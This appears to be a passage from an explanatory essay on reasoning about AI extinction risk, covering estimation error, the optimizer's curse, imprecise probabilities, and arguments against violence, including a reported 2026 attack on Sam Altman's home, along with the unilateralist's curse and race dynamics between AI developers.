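where the variance measures the size of an error and the covariance measures how far two errors go together. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of five percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about seven points, which is useless for a Δp of two points. If they have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.7 points.

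Errors cancel less completely when an act reduces a risk in proportion to its size. A treaty that removed a tenth of the risk would have a Δp of one percentage point if the risk was 10% and three if it was 30%, so the dispute about the level of risk matters again.

The 2026 survey also reports an eight-point difference between slow and rapid AI progress, but this isn't the Δp of any particular policy. A law might slow AI down only a little. Forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also imagine more reckless companies, and a law on speed alone wouldn't make companies less reckless.

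### Does the act help or harm?

Shared errors cancel only if the analyst understands what the act does. Suppose a grant will change the risk of extinction by one in a million, but the chance that it will help is only 51%, with a 49% chance that it will do equal harm. The expected reduction is

(0.51 × 10⁻⁶) − (0.49 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.02 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 50 times smaller than one in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, the grant saves 160 lives on average instead of 8,000.

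Saving even 160 lives would be a good result for a small grant, but small changes in the assumptions turn the expected gain into a loss. If the chance of helping is 49%, the grant loses 160 lives on average. If the chance is 51% but the possible harm is a tenth larger than the possible benefit, it loses about 230. A researcher would need the results of roughly 10,000 similar grants to distinguish a 51% chance from an even one with the usual statistical confidence, and nobody can observe whether even one grant prevented an extinction.

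Some small effects are less doubtful. A vote has a tiny effect, but a voter usually knows which candidate it helps. A better lock on a store of dangerous viruses has an obvious main effect. The direction is much less clear for research that might make AI both safer and more powerful, or for a campaign that might bring about either a treaty or a backlash.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimates also tend to be too high when people use them to choose the best option. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a funder compares 20 projects, each of which would in fact reduce a risk by one in a million. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one in a million. The estimates are right on average, but the funder will choose the project with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 2.9 in a million.

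The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would expect of a typical project, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. If the effects of projects have mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and an estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate (assuming normal distributions) is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose that *m* and τ are both one in a million. A well-studied project has an estimate of 2 in a million with an error of 0.5 in a million, and a speculative one has an estimate of 10 in a million with an error of 10 in a million. The corrected estimates are 1.8 and about 1.1 in a million, so the well-studied project now has the higher estimate.

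Researchers who rank threats can also overestimate the one they rank highest. One blogger simulated a researcher who examines 100 threats and whose estimates are often wrong by a factor of 100 or more. The top-ranked threat typically appeared to have about a 1% chance of destroying humanity, and the median overestimate was by a factor of 60,000.

The blogger acknowledges that this figure depends heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, half of all threats have a true probability below 1 in 5 million, so almost any threat that seems large must have been overestimated. Someone who starts with a different view of how dangerous new technologies are will get a much smaller correction. The simulation still gives a reason to be more skeptical of a danger that stood out in a long list of rough guesses than of one supported by separate evidence.

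### When the argument may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further weakness. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance they have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000. The risk from a mistake is then 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Improving the calculation won't make the overall estimate much more accurate unless it also makes a mistake less likely.

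Such a mistake happened in 1954, when the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

Even if an argument that a risk is low is unsound, other evidence may still show that the risk is low. For example, the Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays at enormous energies. This is evidence about the risk from particle colliders that doesn't depend on a detailed theory of what happens inside them.

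The same reasoning applies to a tiny *benefit*. Suppose a model implies that a project lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁰, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the project has a 49% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 51% chance of raising it by the same amount. This possibility adds an expected harm of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which outweighs the expected benefit, so the project is bad on balance. The problem is even worse for a figure such as Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, since no human argument is nearly that reliable.

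### When the range for Δp includes zero

Some researchers conclude that a single number misrepresents what people know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines that we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. We might guess the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the evidence guarantees only one star and allows up to four. Lohn calls 1/6 our degree of belief in a star and 4/6 its plausibility. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have firm evidence on both sides or almost none, and policymakers would want to know which.

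A related approach represents a person's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that such a high upper limit is a reason to pay attention to the risk, despite the wide range.

It is harder to know what to do when the range for Δp includes zero. Suppose an official has two models of a danger and no basis for saying how likely each is to be right:

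| | Risk if she acts | Risk if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 29% | 30% |
| Second model | 12% | 10% |

Acting lowers the risk by one point or raises it by two. The main rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities give different advice, even if acting costs nothing:

- Under the rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every model. She may therefore do either.
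- If she chooses the option with the best worst case, she should act, because 29% is lower than 30%.
- If she minimizes her largest possible regret, she should wait. Waiting can turn out worse than acting by only one point, while acting can turn out worse than waiting by two.

The worst-case rule depends on the level of risk as well as on Δp, so the official can't use it if she knows only the range of possible values of Δp. If she gave the models precise credences, she should act only if her credence in the first model was above 2/3.

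Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* examines this kind of ignorance. Every act has countless unpredictable effects. Helping someone across a road, for example, may change when people meet and which children are born. Greaves thinks we can usually ignore such effects, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Cases are harder when we have real but conflicting reasons. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a population, which may be good or bad for later generations, and nobody knows how to weigh the serious arguments on each side.

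Andreas Mogensen concluded in 2021 that if we care about the whole future and use the rule of maximality, we may not be required to prefer a highly effective malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. This is because the wish-granting charity may do more good in the long run on some reasonable probabilities. The same reasoning would apply to many efforts to prevent extinction.

Adam Elga objects to imprecise probabilities in general. Suppose someone's credence in an event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each has a positive expected value on some of her probabilities and a negative one on others, so maximality lets her refuse both when she considers them separately. But taking both would earn her $5 for certain. A defender can answer that she should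 consider the bets together, because accepting both is better than refusing both on every probability in her range.

In 2025 Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed bracketing, a way to decide despite such ignorance. Roughly, a person sets aside the effects she is clueless about and chooses based on the rest. A donor might ignore the distant future and support the charity that does more good for people alive today. This restores the usual case for malaria charities, although the advice can depend on how she groups the effects. Bracketing gives little support to a project whose only large potential benefit comes from slightly changing the risk of extinction, when it is unclear whether the project would raise or lower that risk.

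Sometimes the official can also learn more before she chooses. If her two models are equally likely, the risk is 20.5% if she acts now and 20% if she waits. If she could learn from a study which model was right, she would act under the first and wait under the second, and the average risk would be 19.5%. The study is worth doing if it costs little and the delay adds less than half a percentage point to the risk.

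## Do catastrophic stakes justify extreme actions?

Someone who believes that a company's research may kill everyone could conclude that almost anything that might stop it is worth doing, including theft, sabotage or violence. Her argument would go like this:

1. The catastrophe is likely enough to take seriously.
2. The act would make it less likely.
3. The catastrophe would destroy something of enormous value.
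4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.
5. The act is therefore justified, however wrong it would ordinarily be.

Governments have used versions of this argument to defend preventive wars, and companies use it to defend building a dangerous technology before someone less careful does.

### Which premises matter most

Doubts about the overall probability do little to weaken the argument. Suppose an act would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of human extinction, whatever that risk is. If the risk is 10%, Δp is 1 in 100,000, and the act saves 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive, on average. If the risk is 1%, it saves 8,000, and if the risk is 0.1%, it saves 800. Someone willing to kill one person to save 80,000 would presumably also do it to save 800, so persuading her to divide her p(doom) by 100 probably won't change her mind. Persuading her that the overall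 probability is undefined probably won't either, because she needs only the difference her act makes.

Doubts about the act's effect are far more damaging. If the act instead *raises* a 10% risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, it causes 80,000 more deaths on average. High stakes multiply the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success, so the people who most fear a catastrophe have the most reason to fear making it more likely. This applies even to someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed and has nothing left to lose. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post, argues that a rise in the risk from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophic loss. With eight billion people alive, that rise means 80 million more deaths on average.

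Extreme acts provoke strong reactions, so the direction of their effect is especially uncertain. That uncertainty can cancel most of the expected benefit, as it did for the grant in the previous section, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the victims.

To be justified by expected value, an extreme action must also do better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose a campaigner's lawful work over a career would lower the risk of extinction by two in a billion, which saves 16 lives on average. A crime that lowered the risk by one in a billion and sent her to prison would save only eight. The crime is the worse choice even if it works as she hopes and we ignore the harm to its victims.

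The argument is most open to challenge on what the act would do and on whether expected value overrides ordinary morality. The size of the loss is harder to dispute. People can avoid a Pascal's mugging by rejecting fanaticism, the view that a large enough payoff can justify an act however unlikely the payoff is. But the argument doesn't need fanaticism, because with eight billion lives at stake, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

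### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Three days later, federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). They allege that he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, threatened to kill people there, and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives.

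In May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he had warned of "impending extinction" in his writings and that his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis. She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. On July 8 a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The law presumes him innocent unless a court convicts him.

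PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI condemned the attack, and the head of the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

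If the defense is right about the suspect's state of mind, the case is weak evidence of how the argument affects people who are mentally well. It still started a dispute about whether people who warn of extinction can oppose violence without contradicting themselves.

### Why not do more than write articles?

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarizes three criticisms of people who warn of catastrophe. The essayist Jordan Shatal asked what moral framework allows people who believe in an existential threat to only write opinion pieces. The investor Marc Andreessen said people who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought some campaigners' condemnations of violence sounded like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice". A more sympathetic commentator, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),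 didn't blame people who work on AI safety, but said that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action".

One reply is that violence is wrong whatever it achieves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, takes this view although he thinks AI may well kill everyone. "It would be immoral even if it were effective," he writes. He also asks others who share his fears to stop calling AI developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate.

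Another reply is that violence wouldn't lower the risk. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives many reasons. Thousands of researchers on several continents develop AI, so the work would continue elsewhere. Frightened executives might speed up development, and companies might stop publishing research and letting in outside auditors. Politicians would avoid anyone linked to the attackers, and employees with doubts would be afraid to voice them.

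The post's most important reason is that violence could damage cooperation between the United States and China, which it describes as perhaps the only realistic route to safety. It predicts that China's government would refuse to deal with a movement associated with violence. Even a small loss of trust could matter. In the earlier game between two states, each should pause only if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will. If an attack reduced each state's confidence from 70% to 60%, both would race, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 1% to 30%.

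Critics answer that this objection is only strategic. Someone who opposes violence because it doesn't work seems to imply that she would support it if it did. Mowshowitz calls this criticism perhaps the worst argument of all. He thinks people discuss whether violence works because the answer isn't obvious, whereas nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

He is right that people who give one reason may have others. But the critics have found a weakness in the position of anyone who accepts the expected-value premise without limit. Such a person has only the strategic objection to violence, so her opposition depends on facts she might get wrong.

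Those facts are also disputed. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued about studies finding that violence reduces public support for a cause. One objected that successful violent groups can frighten people out of criticizing them, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Another asked whether Hamas's violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. These doubts are a reason not to base the whole case against violence on its results. They don't support using violence, since anyone considering it would need good evidence that it lowers the risk.

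Expected-value reasoning can also answer Shatal's question. A greater danger can justify more effort and expense, but it doesn't make a harmful act more effective. People who want drastic change can campaign for laws. A law against dangerous research would ultimately rest on force too. Yudkowsky's post begins by acknowledging that all government does, but he still sees an important difference between lawful and unlawful violence. One difference is that people can find out what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it. Courts can correct mistakes, and legislators can repeal a bad law. A law can also bind every company in a country at once, while an attack on one company leaves its competitors free to continue.

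### The unilateralist's curse

Careful and unselfish people can also do harm when each of them is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five scientists could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

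1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%.

With 20 scientists, it is 88%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased and the group's average judgment is excellent, because the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants overran much of the country.

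The problem is worse for arguments that reach a large audience. If a million people read a case for extreme action, and each has a one in a million chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help, the probability that at least one reaches that conclusion is about 63%. Writers who make such a case therefore can't rely on their typical reader's good sense.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less readily, so that the group doesn't act too often. They can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can ask how good the act would be given that everyone else has decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, the act's true value and the error in each person's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person has the power to act, she should do so whenever her estimate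 is above zero, but if four people each have that power, each should act only if her estimate is above 1.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied their contemporaries have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that universal conformity might not have had good results in the past. They suggest that the curse may even have helped humanity by offsetting other pressures to conform.

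A commenter on the objection pointed out that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. Slaveholders were not, so their opposition to Tubman was no evidence that she was doing harm. Other people's restraint is much better evidence against acting when they share one's values and have considered the same question. This applies to someone contemplating violence to prevent an AI catastrophe, because people who fear the catastrophe just as much have overwhelmingly rejected violence.

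### Fixed rules for people who make mistakes

A related argument applies to a person acting alone. Suppose an extreme act would do good on one in 1,000 of the occasions when someone considers it, and people judge correctly 95% of the time whether it would. On 100,000 occasions, they would approve 95 of the 100 good acts and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the acts they approved would do good. They would usually do better to follow a fixed rule against such acts, even when an exception seems justified.

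Yudkowsky defended such rules in 2008. He argued that human minds evolved to find sincere-sounding reasons for seizing power, so people should distrust their own conclusion that a terrible act would serve the common good. His argument implies that the error rate is higher than 5% and that the errors favor the person making the judgment.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. A defender of the rule can answer that people can't tell when breaking it would do more good, because the 4,995 mistaken judgments feel just as convincing as the 95 correct ones.

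Enormous stakes make this answer harder to defend. In the example there are about 53 bad acts for every good one, so if each good act did more than 53 times as much good as each bad act did harm, approving them all would do more good than harm on average. A defender of the rule therefore has to show that mistakes also do great harm. She can do so when a misguided act could make the same catastrophe more likely, but the case for a rule is weaker if a mistake can at worst waste some money.

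### Moral constraints and thresholds

Many philosophers reject the expected-value premise. They hold that morality includes constraints, such as a prohibition on killing an innocent person even to save several others. Such constraints explain why violence would be wrong even if it worked, but they are hard to apply to acts that only might kill. A constraint against any risk of killing someone would forbid driving, and one against only those risks above a certain level can give inconsistent verdicts.

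Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described such a case in 2006. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He is probably a murderer but may be innocent. Suppose the constraint allows shooting him if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and the chance is 4%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people. Shooting either one is permissible, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so shooting both seems forbidden. A defender of the constraint could judge each shot separately, but then a company could divide one large risk into many small ones and call each acceptable.

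This problem doesn't weaken the case against a deliberate attack on a person, where the harm is intended and likely. It matters more for someone who releases a product with a small chance of killing everyone.

Other philosophers, such as Michael Moore, accept constraints but think they stop applying when enough is at stake. On this threshold view, it may be wrong to torture one person to save ten but permissible to torture one to save a city. The difficulty is where to put the threshold. Larry Alexander pointed out that if the threshold is 1,000 lives, an act forbidden when 999 people are in danger becomes permissible when one more person is in danger.

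Extinction would exceed any threshold, so if only the size of the disaster matters, the constraint disappears whenever someone can describe an act that has some chance of preventing extinction. Counting *expected* lives instead doesn't help much if future people are included, because with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion saves a million lives on average.

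A more plausible threshold view would also require that the danger is close, the act is likely to prevent it, and nothing less harmful would work. Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" is similar. He argued in 1977 that Britain's bombing of German cities might have been justifiable early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed imminent and Britain had no other way to strike back, but not later. Even the early case is doubtful, because although the danger was real and terrible, it wasn't clear that the bombing would reduce it. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

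### When governments accept the argument

Governments and companies can do far more damage with this argument than any individual. In late 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine".

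A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is a good reason to do a great deal to prevent it, but treating the attack as certain exaggerates the benefit of preventing it by a factor of 100. Suppose a preventive war would kill 50,000 people and would definitely stop an attack that has a 1% chance of killing a million. On average, the war would prevent 10,000 deaths, a fifth of the number it would cause. If the attack were certain, the war would prevent 20 times as many deaths as it caused.

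The doctrine also contradicts itself if the war has a 1% chance of causing a different nuclear attack, because the government would have to treat one attack as certain if it fights and the other as certain if it doesn't. In practice, officials would probably apply the doctrine only to the danger they were already worried about. Fear of weapons of mass destruction was central to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, where inspectors later found no stockpiles.

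### Risking everyone's life for a benefit

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers if he can jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to AI companies that release increasingly powerful systems, and thinks the companies have an even stronger duty to hold back, because they don't know the size of the risk, they endanger billions of people instead of a few, and they haven't asked those people for permission. In *With great power comes great responsibility* (2025), he calls their conduct "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity".

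He bases his case on his judgment that the risk is above 10%, and on the principle that developers must show that a system is safe before they release it. He doesn't rely on expected value alone, because he thinks multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses is too controversial to settle the matter. He still takes a one in a million chance of killing everyone very seriously, since it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

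The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and has put his own at 2%. He would accept some risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Suppose those dangers have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that AI would reduce this to 2% while adding an independent 2% risk of its own. The total risk would then fall from 5% to about 4%, so building AI would make people safer. But Häggström points out that a company can't apply the 2% limit to each release separately. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

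If everyone affected by a large project had to consent, hardly any such project could go ahead, and one mistaken objector could block something valuable. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as another form of the unilateralist's curse. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risk and candidates campaign on it. Although he considers the companies' conduct morally impermissible, he calls for regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements.

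### Building it first

Many people at AI companies share Häggström's fears. He suggests that they continue partly because each company believes humanity will be safer if that company builds superintelligence first. This is also an argument for extreme action, and the people who make it are certain to gain a lot.

To test it, suppose a careful company's system would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, and the rival builds its system with probability *r*, the risk is 0.20*r*. Building first lowers the risk only if *r* is above 3/4, and only if it stops the rival. If both companies build and the risks are independent, the total is

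1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%,

which is worse than leaving the field to the rival. The careful company might still help by inventing safety methods that others adopt, but that benefit would have to outweigh the added danger.

The history of the AI industry suggests that new companies don't stop existing ones. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. This resembles the unilateralist's curse because each group acted on its own judgment that the world needed another AI developer.

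Whether fear of a catastrophe will slow such a race depends on what the competitors think restraint would achieve. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), only the winner gets the prize, but a catastrophe would harm everyone. Competitors then deploy early even when they expect a loss on average, and a higher risk doesn't deter them. This makes sense for a competitor who expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result for countries. In its model, once the risk is high enough, a country does best to pause even if its rival keeps racing.

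If a company is building a dangerous system only because its rivals would build one anyway, an enforceable agreement that stopped them all would remove its reason to continue. Its leaders should therefore support such an agreement even if it meant losing their lead.
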